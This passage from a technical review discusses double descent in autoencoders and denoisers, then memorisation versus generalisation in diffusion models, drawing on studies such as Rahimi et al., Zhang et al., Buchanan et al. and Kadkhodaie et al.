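The small autoencoder's test loss in the previous section peaked even though its data contained no noise, but it was an extreme case. Researchers disagreed about whether autoencoders with denser data and wider codes show double descent. Whether they do depends mostly on how much noise the training data contain, and on whether the network has to reproduce that noise or remove it.

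### The case against double descent

Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath (2023) conjectured in *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* that networks trained without labels never show double descent. They chose autoencoders because Marina Dubova had reported double descent in one the year before, at a position that did not seem to depend on the network's capacity.

Each sample began as 20 random numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into 50 features, and noise was added to every feature. The input dimension d was 50, and the intrinsic dimension r would have been 20 without the noise. The autoencoders had one hidden layer on each side of the code and trained on 5,000 samples. The test loss fell steadily as the hidden layers widened, but it fell and then rose as the code widened. No combination of widths gave a peak in test loss followed by a second fall.

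Lupidi and colleagues argue that any peak should have appeared, since the training loss was very low over much of the range. But a low training loss doesn't prove that the networks had fitted the noise, which had only 1% of the signal's power. A code of width 20 can carry the whole signal and discard most of the noise, and the training loss did drop at about that width. A network that had learned the 20-dimensional subspace, and nothing about individual samples, would behave the same way.

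They also cite theoretical work on principal component analysis, which Gedon (2023) presents in the slides *No double descent in PCA*. The method reduces each input to its top principal components and fits a linear regression that predicts a separate label from them. The error of ordinary linear regression peaks when the number of features is close to the number of samples, but the error of regression on the components does not. In a later paper, *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön attribute the lack of a peak to regularisation. Both analyses measure the error in predicting the label, so they provide little evidence about reconstruction.

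### Varying the noise

Rahimi, Refael and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, published in 2025. They kept the 20 underlying numbers, the 50 features, the 5,000 training samples and the network design, but made the noise much stronger and added it to only a chosen share of the training samples. They also tested every network on 10,000 clean samples, so a network that had learned the noise would do badly.

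The hidden layers ranged from 4 to 500 units, with code widths of 25, 30 and 45. One of the figures required training 12,500 networks. The table shows how the test loss changed as the hidden layers widened. The last row is from the earlier experiment.

| Share of noisy samples | Noise power divided by signal power | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 32 | No peak |
| Higher shares | 32 | A peak and a second fall |
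| 100% | 32 | A peak, a second fall and a further rise |
| 80% | 1 | No peak |
| 100% (Lupidi and colleagues) | 0.01 | No peak |

A larger share of noisy samples raised the test loss and moved its peak towards larger networks. Rahimi and colleagues attribute this to networks needing more capacity to memorise more noise. The position of the peak also depended on the code width.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the peak had already disappeared when noise and signal were equally strong, and Lupidi and colleagues used noise a hundred times weaker than the signal. Their conjecture about all self-supervised learning was too broad, although their data were sound.

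But the noise in the second experiment is extreme. At the strongest setting in the table, a clean test sample is less than a fifth as long as a typical noisy training sample. The test therefore also measures how well a network handles inputs unlike most of those it trained on. A mismatch between training and test data can cause a peak by itself. Rahimi and colleagues found irregular test losses when they changed the matrix that generates the test features, though not when the change was small.

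The peak also appeared in convolutional autoencoders trained on noisy MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and in networks trained with a different noise distribution. Autoencoders trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells sometimes showed three descents. Corrupting the same features in every sample had less regular effects. On the gene data, corrupting more features even lowered the test loss.

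### Sample size, training time and the parameter count

More training data can make these autoencoders worse. When 70% of the samples were noisy and the noise was 32 times as strong as the signal, networks in one range of sizes had a higher test loss after training on 10,000 samples than on 5,000. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger network, so the peak in test loss moves to larger sizes. A network past the peak for 5,000 samples can therefore be close to the peak for 10,000.

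Rahimi and colleagues also kept the network fixed and gradually increased the number of training samples. In some settings the test loss showed a full double descent, and in others it rose and fell irregularly. The training loss rose throughout, as expected when a network of fixed size has more data to fit.

The test loss also fell, rose and fell again as training continued, and it was higher with more noise. This happened with milder noise than in the table's first three rows. A run that ended during the rise would look like ordinary overfitting.

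The peak is hard to explain by counting parameters. Lupidi and colleagues expected it where the number of parameters equals the number of values to fit, which is 5,000 × 50 = 250,000. The largest network in the synthetic experiments, with hidden layers of 500 units and a code of width 45, had about 96,000 parameters, and the second fall had already begun at smaller sizes. By this count, none of these networks was overparameterised. The largest networks trained on the gene data were, with nearly 8 million parameters for 5 million values.

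Other results suggest that a peak doesn't require an exact fit. Ham and colleagues found one in linear denoisers whose codes were too narrow to fit the training set, and *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a training loss above zero at the peak in a rerun of the toy autoencoder.

The 5,000 samples were also plentiful by most measures, numbering 100 times the input dimension and 250 times the intrinsic dimension. They were few only relative to the number of parameters, which reached 19 per sample. These experiments provide little evidence about training sets smaller than the input dimension.

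### Why linear autoencoders have no peak

Rahimi and colleagues prove that widening the code of a linear autoencoder never increases its error on clean data. At its optimum, the network projects each input onto the top k principal directions u₁, …, u_k of the noisy training set. Its squared error on a clean sample x is

‖x‖² − (u₁·x)² − … − (u_k·x)².

Each extra code dimension subtracts another squared term from the error, so the error can only fall or stay the same. Noise can cause the network to learn poor directions, but even these don't add error. Widening the other layers has no effect, provided the code remains the narrowest layer. The paper's experiments with linear networks agree with both predictions.

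The theorem assumes that the training samples span the whole input space, which requires n ≥ d. It therefore doesn't cover the n < d case from the second section. It also compares networks trained on the same samples, so it doesn't rule out a peak as n grows.

Still, there is reason to doubt a sharp peak for n < d. When the weights start near zero, gradient descent finds a projection, and the error of a projection never exceeds the squared length of the input. If the code is wide enough to fit every sample, adding samples only enlarges their span, which cannot increase the error on a clean input. This guarantee fails if the starting weights are large and random. Lupidi and colleagues tested a linear autoencoder with 25 input features on training sets of 8 to 1.1 million samples and saw no peak.

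### Why linear denoisers do have one

Sonthalia and Nadakuditi (2023) show in *Training Data Size Induced Double Descent for Denoising Feedforward Neural Networks* that the test error of a linear denoising autoencoder follows a double descent curve as the number of training samples grows. They derive a formula for this error that is exact in the limit of large dimensions when the clean data lie on a line, and an approximate formula for data on an r-dimensional subspace.

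An example with two samples in two dimensions shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the clean samples are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and noise turns them into (1.2, 1) and (1.8, 1.6). A plain linear autoencoder without a bottleneck, trained on the noisy points, learns the identity map, so it returns the clean input (1, 0) unchanged.

A linear denoiser must map the noisy points to the clean ones, and only one matrix does this. Its first output coordinate is −3.33 times the first input coordinate plus 5 times the second. The matrix must have large entries to send the noisy points to the right targets because those points lie in almost the same direction. As a result, it maps the clean input (1, 0) to (−3.33, 0), and an error of 0.1 in the second input coordinate changes the output by 0.5.

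Let X be the matrix whose columns are the clean samples, and Z the matrix of noisy ones. The plain autoencoder learns ZZ⁺ and the denoiser learns XZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a version of the inverse that exists for any matrix. When n is close to d, Z⁺ contains very large values. These cancel exactly in ZZ⁺, which is a projection, but not in XZ⁺.

*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) extends the formula to training samples that depend on one another and test samples from a different distribution on the same subspace. The peak persists, and the predicted errors are within 1% of those measured on realistic low-rank data. The theory doesn't cover data that lie only approximately on a flat subspace, as real data do.

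The best amount of training noise also depends on n. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi find that a denoiser can do better if its training samples are noisier than the test samples, and that the best ratio between the training and test signal-to-noise levels follows a double descent curve. Extra noise acts as a regulariser here because it makes the noisy training points less likely to line up.

Code width can add a second peak to the test error. When Ham and colleagues increased k and d together on CIFAR-10 images, their linear denoiser had this peak at values of d above n.

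The same amplification occurs outside neural networks. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstruct maps of sea surface temperature from a few sensors. The error can peak dramatically, depending on the algorithm, the noise and the sensor locations. They trace the peak to particular sensors and combinations of sensors, and reduce it with regularisation.

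### Batch mixing and anomaly detection

Rahimi and colleagues also tested whether larger autoencoders help with other tasks. The first was combining measurements of gene activity from different laboratories, where differences in equipment can hide similarities between cells. They trained autoencoders on 5,000 cells from one laboratory's dataset, using 1,000 genes per cell, and then encoded cells from four other datasets.

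The score depends on which datasets each code's ten nearest neighbours come from. A score of 1 means the datasets are completely separate, and a lower score means better mixing. The largest networks scored best, at 0.75, and networks near the peak scored worst. Small networks scored in between, but they reconstructed their own training data poorly.

A score of 0.75 is still some way from complete mixing, which would give about 0.5 for two datasets of equal size. A low score also doesn't show that the codes are useful, because an encoder that gave every cell a random code would mix the datasets perfectly but lose all the biological information. On the synthetic data, the smallest networks, which had four hidden units, mixed the two sources better than the largest. Rahimi and colleagues suspect that these small networks had discarded too much information to keep the sources apart. Mixing scores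 would be more convincing alongside a test of whether the codes still separate cell types.

The second task was anomaly detection on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks received 40 yes-or-no attributes of each face instead of the picture. The training set had 3,000 entries, some of them anomalies. The measure was the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen normal sample.

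Small networks detected anomalies best, followed by the largest networks, and intermediate ones did worst. The reconstruction loss on normal faces had no second descent, so it did not show that intermediate networks were a bad choice. According to the abstract, overparameterised models improve anomaly detection, but on this dataset they improve only on intermediate models. A small network would be the better choice, and it also takes less compute to train.

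### Learned structure or the identity map

Rahimi and colleagues interpret the second descent as learning. They argue that large networks have enough capacity to both memorise the noise and extract the signal. The networks may instead be moving closer to the identity map, which would also lower the test loss.

Some of Rahimi and colleagues' own results fit the second explanation. When the code and hidden layers were wider than the 50 input features, both linear and nonlinear networks reached zero loss on training and test data. They concluded that these networks had learned the identity map and left them out of the main study. A linear autoencoder with a code of width 45 discards only five of the 50 directions, so it loses little of a clean sample whether or not it has found the signal.

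An autoencoder probably would not find much of the signal in the noisiest data. When 90% of the samples are noisy and the noise is 32 times as strong as the signal, the signal raises the variance in its 20 directions by only about 9% on average. But a linear network with a code of width 25 must discard half of all directions, so a good reconstruction at that width would be better evidence of learned structure.

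The synthetic anomaly tests don't show whether large networks learned more than an approximate identity map. These networks gave normal samples smaller errors than anomalies, which a perfect identity map could not do. But if anomalies have 32 times the power of normal samples, a network that loses the same small fraction of every input will give anomalies 32 times the error.

A better test is to give the network a noisy input and compare its output with the clean original, because the identity map would leave all the noise in place. Rahimi and colleagues did this with three convolutional autoencoders, which had 3, 5 and 60 channels per layer. They trained the networks on MNIST, with noise in half of the training images. The 60-channel network produced the cleanest digits, followed by the 3-channel network. The 5-channel network, which was near the peak, did worst.

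The largest network reduced the noise, although none of these networks had been trained to do so, and it also reconstructed clean digits better than the network near the peak. Together, these results are good evidence that it had learned something about digits. The noise reduction alone would not be enough, because at the highest noise levels even a blank image is closer to the original than the noisy input is. A network could therefore reduce the noise by dimming every image, but dimming would not improve its reconstructions of clean digits.

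The same test would be more precise on the synthetic data. A network that had learned the 20-dimensional subspace would keep about 40% (20/50) of the noise power in a new input. A linear code of width 45 would keep about 90%, and the identity map 100%. Measuring this percentage at each hidden width would show which of the three values it approaches during the second descent.

### A second descent that ends in memorisation

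Diffusion models have to remove noise from their input, so the identity map is not a good solution for them. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained image denoisers with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. They made a fixed number m of noisy copies of each photograph and trained for two million steps.

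The test loss on new photographs showed a double descent, but the second fall ended above the first minimum, so the largest networks did worse than some much smaller ones. The final loss was higher at low noise levels.

To find out why, Urfin and colleagues also measured the loss on the training photographs with fresh noise. In the largest networks, this loss became very small while the loss on new photographs stayed high. These networks had learned to remove new noise from the training images, which brought them close to the empirical denoiser, the weighted average of training samples described in the first section. Comparing the two losses distinguishes memorised images from learned structure, which the test loss alone cannot do.

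They also split the error into variance and bias. The variance, which reflects how much the result changes between training sets and starting weights, fell after the peak, as in ordinary regression. The bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over those differences, kept growing. Training still found a well-behaved solution among those that fit the data, but it worked well for the training photographs and not for faces in general.

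A simplified model explains why most experiments with diffusion models show no second fall in test loss. It has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only its output weights are trained. The test loss starts to rise when the number of hidden units is comparable to n, the number of training images, but peaks only when it is comparable to n × m, where m is the number of noisy copies of each image. In practice m is about 2,000, because training adds fresh noise each time it revisits an image. With 5,000 images, the rise would begin at around 5,000 hidden units and the peak at around 10 million. Ordinary diffusion models lie between these two sizes, where a larger network memorises more.

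Large networks are still the best choice if training stops early enough. In the experiments, early stopping removed both the peak and the high final loss, and the best large networks then outperformed networks of every size trained to the end. A penalty on the squared weights had the same effect in the simplified model.

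## A two-layer denoising autoencoder that stores either samples or cluster statistics

The largest image denoisers in the previous section came close to the empirical denoiser, which memorises its training set completely. This function minimises the training loss of any denoising autoencoder, yet many trained denoisers end up far from it. For a network with one hidden layer, we can work out some of the solutions training could reach, along with their weights and codes.

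### Why the exact minimum returns the training set

At noise level σ, several training samples could have produced the same noisy input y, and those closer to y are more likely sources. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the samples, each weighted by the probability that it produced y. This is the empirical denoiser from the first section, f(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

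Suppose two training samples are at distances 1 and 1.2 from y. At σ = 1 their weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the output is a blend. At σ = 0.2 the weights are 0.996 and 0.004. A diffusion model finishes at noise levels near zero, where one sample has all the weight, so its final image is that sample.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard identity that any denoiser's training loss equals the empirical denoiser's loss plus the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy training samples. Even the best denoiser for the true data distribution therefore has a higher training loss than the empirical denoiser. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* identifies this gap as a cause of memorisation. A denoiser that generalises has not minimised its training loss, either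 because the network cannot represent the minimum or because training did not reach it.

### The network and its clusters

In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhang and colleagues study the network

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx).

The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ each have d rows and k columns, and there are no biases. If the inner product of the input and a hidden unit's column of W₁ is positive, the unit adds a multiple of its column of W₂ to the output. The k activations form the code. The loss is the average squared error at one fixed noise level, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

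The theorem assumes that the data form tight clusters, with each sample's distance from its cluster's mean at most a small fraction of the mean's length. It also assumes that any two cluster means have a negative inner product, so the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

The proof uses the ReLU as a switch. If a unit's column points towards one cluster, its input is positive for that cluster's samples and negative for all others, so the unit is active only for its own cluster. Within each cluster, the network is then linear, and the loss splits into one linear problem per cluster. The solution of each is known. W₁ and W₂ are equal, and their columns span the cluster's top principal directions, measured from the origin. If the cluster's samples have a mean squared component v along one of these directions, and λ = 0, the network multiplies that direction by

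v / (v + σ²).

With σ = 0.2, this factor is 0.96 for v = 1 and 0.5 for v = 0.04, so the network keeps strong directions and weakens those that the noise dominates.

Noise sometimes switches a unit on or off, so the actual minimum differs slightly from this solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks exponentially as the noise falls relative to the margin, which is how far the units' inputs stay from zero.

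### One unit for each sample

If there are at least as many hidden units as samples, each sample can be a cluster of its own, with one unit. The unit's column is then the sample itself multiplied by

r = √((‖x‖² − nλ) / (‖x‖⁴ + σ²‖x‖²)),

and the columns of any spare units are zero.

For samples of length 1, noise of standard deviation 0.2 and no weight decay, r = √(1/1.04), or about 0.981. A noisy copy of x gives the unit an activation of 0.981(1 + 0.2z), where z is a standard Gaussian for the noise along x. The output is 0.962(1 + 0.2z)x, which is always a multiple of x because the network removes the noise in the other d − 1 directions. The expected loss is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.0385. In 1,000 dimensions the noise has an average squared length of 40, so the network removes about 99.9% of the squared error.

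The two-layer network is still not the empirical denoiser, which has a loss below 0.001 at the same noise level for five samples of length 1 placed as far apart as possible. The network does worse because it has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and noise along x changes the length of the output. For the same reason, the weights store a sample's direction much better than its length, so an image's pattern is recoverable but not its contrast. A sample ten times as long would have a column of length 0.9998 instead of 0.981.

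The code of a training sample has one large activation and zeros elsewhere, which Zhang and colleagues call spiky. The loss alone does not require this, so a network can also memorise a sample with an evenly spread code. If 100 units, each with a tenth of the active unit's column, replaced that unit, the output, the loss and the weight penalty would stay the same, but the code would have 100 activations of about 0.098 instead of one of 0.98.

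Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such alternatives but argue that optimisers like Adam favour the spiky solution because the loss surface is smoother there, by the measure relevant to these optimisers. In their tests, RMSprop, Adam and AdamW all reached it, and changing the random seed only reordered the columns. Plain gradient descent could behave differently because it lacks adaptive step sizes, as it did in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments with attractors.

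### Many samples for each unit

With few units and many samples per cluster, the columns span each cluster's main directions, which approach those of the source as the number of samples grows. On new data, each direction the network keeps adds vσ²/(v + σ²) to the loss, and each direction it drops adds v. Estimating the directions from n samples adds an error proportional to 1/n. The first term of the published bound is smaller, vσ⁴/(v + σ²)², because it omits the noise that passes through the kept directions. For v = 1 and σ = 0.2, the published term is 0.0015, while the loss from a kept direction is 0.0385.

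The input dimension d does not appear in the first two terms, so the loss can be low if each cluster varies mainly in a few directions. Two networks trained on separate large samples should also learn nearly the same denoiser, as researchers have seen with image denoisers.

The codes are now more even because of the ReLU. A cluster's units must all stay active for its samples, or the network would no longer be linear there. The columns therefore cannot be the principal directions, because samples usually lie on both sides of zero along most of them. Each column has to be a mixture that includes part of the cluster's mean. In the arrangement with the largest margin, the units respond equally to the mean, so with 25 units, each response is a fifth of the mean's length. Zhang and colleagues call such codes balanced.

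Duplicates produce a mixture of the two cases. Exact copies of one sample form a cluster with a single direction, so the network can give them one column that stores the sample, while other units learn the main directions of well-sampled clusters. Under the general formula with weight decay, a sample of length 1 has a nonzero column only if it appears more than nλ times, which is more than ten times for 10,000 samples and λ = 0.001. The toy autoencoder with a two-number code similarly stored a sample that appeared five times and ignored those that appeared once.

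### Tests on faces and Gaussian clusters

The network trained on five CelebA faces stored them in its weights, as the theorem predicts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 faces, its weight columns showed general patterns of variation instead. Given a noisy unseen face, the first network returned a clean picture that looked like a training face, while the second kept the features of the input. Zhang and colleagues also trained sets of these networks for noise levels from 0.02 to 2 and used them as diffusion models. The sets trained on five faces generated copies, while those trained on 10,000 generated new faces.

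These runs differ in more than the number of faces. Zhang and colleagues chose the five faces because they were clearly separable. The larger run also used a tenth of the learning rate, a hundredth of the weight decay and 80 times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the contrast between the runs stays clear under moderate changes to these settings.

A more direct test of the formula used a network with 50 hidden units, trained on 5,000 artificial samples from each of two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The network learned 25 directions per cluster, and their strengths and orientations agreed with the theorem.

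Large diffusion models are much deeper than this network, but may behave like it near a given image. Zhang and colleagues computed the Jacobians of two of them, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and EDM. The Jacobian had very low rank near memorised images and was dominated by the memorised image, whereas it reflected the wider structure of the data near new images.

### Detecting copies from their codes

If memorised images have spiky codes, a detector can use the codes to identify which generated images are copies. It adds a little noise to a generated image, runs it through the model without a text prompt, and computes the standard deviation of the activations in one layer, treating a high value as a sign of a copy.

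Zhang and colleagues tested this detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion transformer (DiT) trained on part of ImageNet, and an EDM model trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with an earlier detector that also needs no prompt. AUROC (called ROC-AUC in the previous section) is the chance that a copy scores higher than a new image. The last two columns give the share of copies found when 1% of new images trigger a false alarm.

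| Model | AUROC, codes | AUROC, earlier detector | Copies found, codes | Copies found, earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| DiT | 0.995 | 0.971 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM | 0.998 | 0.713 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, a detector that uses the prompt did almost exactly as well, with an AUROC of 0.986, but took twice as long. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it works without a prompt.

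The test was easier than real use would be. For DiT and EDM, Zhang and colleagues labelled an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out the rest. This excluded partial copies, which are probably the hardest cases. The EDM test also had only 100 new images, so its 1% false alarm rate corresponds to a single image.

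The standard deviation is a poor measure of spikiness in wide layers because it depends mostly on the overall size of the activations. In a layer of 1,000 units, a code of length 1 has a standard deviation of 0.0316 if only one unit is active and 0.0312 if 25 units are equally active. The detector may therefore rely partly on memorised images producing larger activations. But Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio of the code's ℓ4 norm to its ℓ2 norm separates the images about as well. This ratio doesn't depend on overall size, and in the same example it falls from 1 with one active unit to 0.45 with 25, so spikiness itself does seem to be informative.

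A spiky code shows that the network is using stored samples to process the input, but it does not prove that the input was in the training set. In the network trained on five faces, unseen faces also had spiky codes, because each activated the few stored faces it resembled.

### Steering

Zhang and colleagues also edited images by changing their codes. They generated 100 images in a target style with Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged their activations, and added a multiple of this average to another image's activations during the last 20 of 40 generation steps. As they increased the multiple, new images took on the style gradually, while memorised images barely changed at first and then changed abruptly. The same contrast appeared when they edited a single layer, but they illustrated it with example images and gave no score.

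The two-layer network does not fully explain this contrast. Its decoder is linear, so adding a fixed vector to the code changes the output by the same amount whether the code is spiky or balanced. The abrupt change must come from later nonlinear layers or from repeated denoising. Repeated denoising could plausibly cause it, since each step could pull an edited copy back towards the stored image unless the edit is large enough.

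Neither experiment tests whether balanced codes are more useful for classification, which would take a linear probe or a similar test.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that these local minima exist, but not that training reaches them or that no other minimum has a lower loss. Having at least n hidden units therefore makes memorisation possible but not certain. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) finds that training dynamics can prevent memorisation even in highly overparameterised models.

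Requiring negative inner products is restrictive when each sample is its own cluster. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 vectors can all have negative inner products with one another, so the memorising case covers at most d + 1 samples. It also excludes raw images with pixel values from 0 to 1, whose inner products cannot be negative.

The margin also shrinks as samples are added. The sum of n vectors of length 1 cannot have a negative squared length, so their inner products cannot all be below −1/(n − 1). For five samples this limit is −0.25, and with noise of 0.2 each wrong unit switches on for about one noisy input in ten, so the loss of 0.0385 is only approximate. For 101 samples the limit is −0.01, and each wrong unit switches on for almost half the noisy inputs. Longer samples help because only the ratio of noise to sample length matters.

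The requirement is weaker when the network generalises, because it applies only to the cluster means. The 10,000 faces did not meet even this weaker requirement, but the network still generated new faces and had balanced codes.

The evidence for memorisation beyond the theorem's conditions is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a few overlapping images, the weights held a processed version of the images, approximately a set of perpendicular directions spanning them. They treat this as support for the same account, but, as with the linear autoencoder, the span does not necessarily identify the individual samples.

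### The model size at which memorising becomes cheaper

A model too small to store its whole training set could still store part of it. Buchanan and colleagues propose that a trained model will do this when storing part of the set gives a lower training loss than learning the source of the data.

The data come from K equally common Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation s in every direction. The model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, and training adjusts their means and shared variance. Model size here means M, not the number of weights. With M = K the model can match the source, and with M = n and zero variance it can become the empirical denoiser.

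They compare two reference denoisers, the correct one for the source and an empirical denoiser that stores only M of the n samples. In high dimensions, their training losses exceed that of the full empirical denoiser by about

- d s² / (1 + ψs²) for the correct denoiser
- C(1 − M/n) d s² for the one that stores M samples

where ψ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the noisy input and C is between 1 and 2. Samples that the second denoiser has stored add nothing to its excess loss. For each of the others, it returns a stored sample from the same cluster, at a squared distance of about 2ds², or an average of several, which can be closer.

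The second loss falls as M grows, and at a single noise level the two are equal when

M = n(1 − 1/(C(1 + ψs²))).

For s = 1, ψ = 1.5 and C = 2, this gives M = 0.8n. Training covers many noise levels, so the overall threshold depends on the weight of each, but it should still be proportional to n.

Buchanan and colleagues tested this in 64 settings, with 50 to 200 samples, 30 to 60 dimensions and 3 to 12 clusters. They counted an output as memorised if the nearest training sample was at most a third as far away as the second nearest. In their fitted model, at least half of the outputs are memorised once the number of Gaussians, M, reaches about 0.8 times the number of samples, n, or 160 Gaussians for 200 samples. This prediction was accurate to within one or two Gaussians on average, including in settings they had not used for the fit. They saw a similar transition with simple coloured images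 of clothing.

Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights of the noise levels to match the observed thresholds, so the theory did not predict the number 0.8. The experiments do support the prediction that the threshold grows in proportion to n, whatever the dimension or the number of clusters. The researchers started each Gaussian at a training sample and gave it almost no variance, because random starting values made training fail. This start favours memorisation, yet the smaller models moved away from it and generalised.

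The model changed gradually, although its outputs changed suddenly. As M increased, the learned variance fell steadily and the means moved closer to training samples, even while the model still generalised.

This model also shows how memorisation differs from overfitting. A denoiser that stores only a few of its training samples has similarly high losses on training and test data. Measured by the gap between those losses, it hardly overfits, although every image it generates is a copy of a training sample.

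Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that explaining how diffusion models generalise requires new theory that goes beyond both classical statistical learning theory and the work on benign overfitting. Benign overfitting occurs when a supervised model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well.

Model size and training labels can both influence memorisation. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu et al., 2025) found that giving the training images random, uninformative labels can strongly increase memorisation.

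### Denoisers with the smallest weights

Adding biases lets a two-layer network remove the noise along a stored sample as well. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, study such networks with a skip connection. They require the network to map every point within a distance ρ of a training sample exactly to that sample. Among the networks that do this, they analyse the one with the smallest weights, not counting the biases and the skip connection.

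When one sample is zero and the others are at right angles to each other, this network has a simple formula. It handles the direction of each nonzero sample separately. If the sample has length L and the input has component z along it, the output component is

- 0 if z is below ρ
- L if z is above L − ρ
- L(z − ρ)/(L − 2ρ) in between

The slope in the middle range is above 1, so repeated passes push nearly every component to 0 or L.

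Suppose the training samples are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ρ = 0.1. The input (0.7, 0.8) becomes (0.75, 0.875), and further passes take it to (1, 1). This point is the sum of two training samples but is not a training sample. In general, the stable points are all the sums of distinct training samples, which form the corners of a box. With 30 nonzero samples and the origin, the box has about a billion corners, and only 31 of them are training samples.

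Zeno and colleagues regard these sums as a form of generalisation because they are new combinations. For images it would be weak, since adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure. The researchers suggest that adding features in the deeper layers of a larger network could produce more meaningful combinations.

Experiments tested the theory on networks trained on 30 perpendicular samples in 30 dimensions. About 99% of the sums of two samples were stable, compared with 83% of the sums of three and 25% of the sums of four. With the noise level fixed, almost all of 500 random starting points ended at a sum. A full diffusion process, in which the noise level falls, ended at training samples much more often, because its early steps pull every point towards the average of the training set. Some runs ended elsewhere on the surface of the box because the process finished before they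 reached a corner.

When the training set was smaller, more runs ended at a training sample. Weight decay also affected where runs ended. When Zeno and colleagues trained with ordinary Adam and no weight decay, runs ended at training samples or elsewhere on the surface of the box, but not at sums.

The analysis shares some limits with that of Zhang and colleagues. In d dimensions, a set of perpendicular samples plus zero can have at most d + 1 points. Zeno and colleagues added points from the surface of the box to reach 40 and 50 samples, and almost all runs still ended on that surface. The theory also requires the network to remove noise in every direction around each sample. Zeno and colleagues approximated this with 500 noisy copies of each sample in 30 dimensions, but real training sets usually provide fewer noisy copies per image than the image has dimensions.

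## Image denoisers trained on separate halves of a dataset

If the theory in the previous section applies to larger networks, two denoisers trained on separate large samples should learn nearly the same function. A direct test is to train two image denoisers on different pictures, start both from the same noise, and compare what they generate. If both produce the same new picture, it cannot depend much on the particular images either network was trained on.

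### Two sets of faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran this test on CelebA faces of 80 × 80 pixels in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained one network on each of two non-overlapping sets of n photographs, with n ranging from 1 to 100,000. They removed near-duplicates beforehand, since copies of one photograph in both sets could make the networks agree. Each network was a U-Net with 7.6 million weights and no biases. It did not receive the noise level as an input, so the same function had to work at every level.

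| Images in each set | Pictures generated from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Two different faces, each nearly identical to one in that network's training set |
| 1,000 | Two different faces, each similar to a training image but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face from both networks, unlike any in either training set |

At 100,000 images, each network also had the same error on training and test photographs at every noise level. The agreement between the networks is stronger evidence of generalisation, because two different functions can have the same average error. But the agreement isn't perfect. From one starting noise, the networks produced different faces, and their paths separated about halfway through the process.

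The same change occurred with photographs of bedrooms, and with a smaller network that has 700,000 weights and no downsampling. With 100 bedroom photographs in the training set, the outputs were patchworks of training images rather than whole copies. Larger pictures required more training images, but not in proportion to their size. Going from 40 to 80 pixels a side raised the number needed by far more than going from 80 to 160 did. The researchers enlarged the network along with the pictures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of d.

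Network size seems to matter here. By a rough count, 1,000 photographs contain 6.4 million pixels, close to the network's 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 photographs contain about 84 times as many pixels as the network has weights. The network was therefore probably too small to store the largest training set exactly, so the experiment provides little evidence about overparameterised networks.

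Agreement between two networks doesn't show that they are right. Two networks that returned uniform grey for every input would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this. They define generalisation as independence from the training set, which leaves open how close the learned distribution is to the true one. The generated faces look realistic, which rules out uniform grey outputs but not subtler errors that both networks share.

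### What the denoiser keeps and what it removes

To explain why 100,000 images are enough, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the Jacobian of the trained denoiser. In a ReLU network without biases, the output for a noisy image y is exactly the Jacobian at y multiplied by y. If the Jacobian is symmetric, which is true of the best possible denoiser and approximately true of the trained ones, then

f(y) = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · y) eᵢ,

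where the eᵢ are its eigenvectors and the λᵢ its eigenvalues. The denoiser measures the image along each direction eᵢ, multiplies the result by λᵢ and adds everything up. In a linear autoencoder the directions are the same for every input, but here they change with the image.

If the directions are fixed and the clean image has component c along one of them, the best multiplier for that direction is c²/(c² + σ²), as in the two-layer denoiser. This is close to 1 when c² is much larger than σ² and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The remaining squared error is σ² times the sum of the multipliers. If 50 multipliers are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the error is about 50σ², less than 1% of the 6,400σ² of noise in an image with 6,400 pixel values. A good denoiser therefore needs directions in which a few components describe most of the image.

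In the network trained on 100,000 faces, these directions were wave patterns that follow the outlines of the face and fill its smooth regions. Finer waves had smaller multipliers. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They propose that convolutional denoisers favour these patterns whatever the training data, and that the patterns happen to suit photographs.

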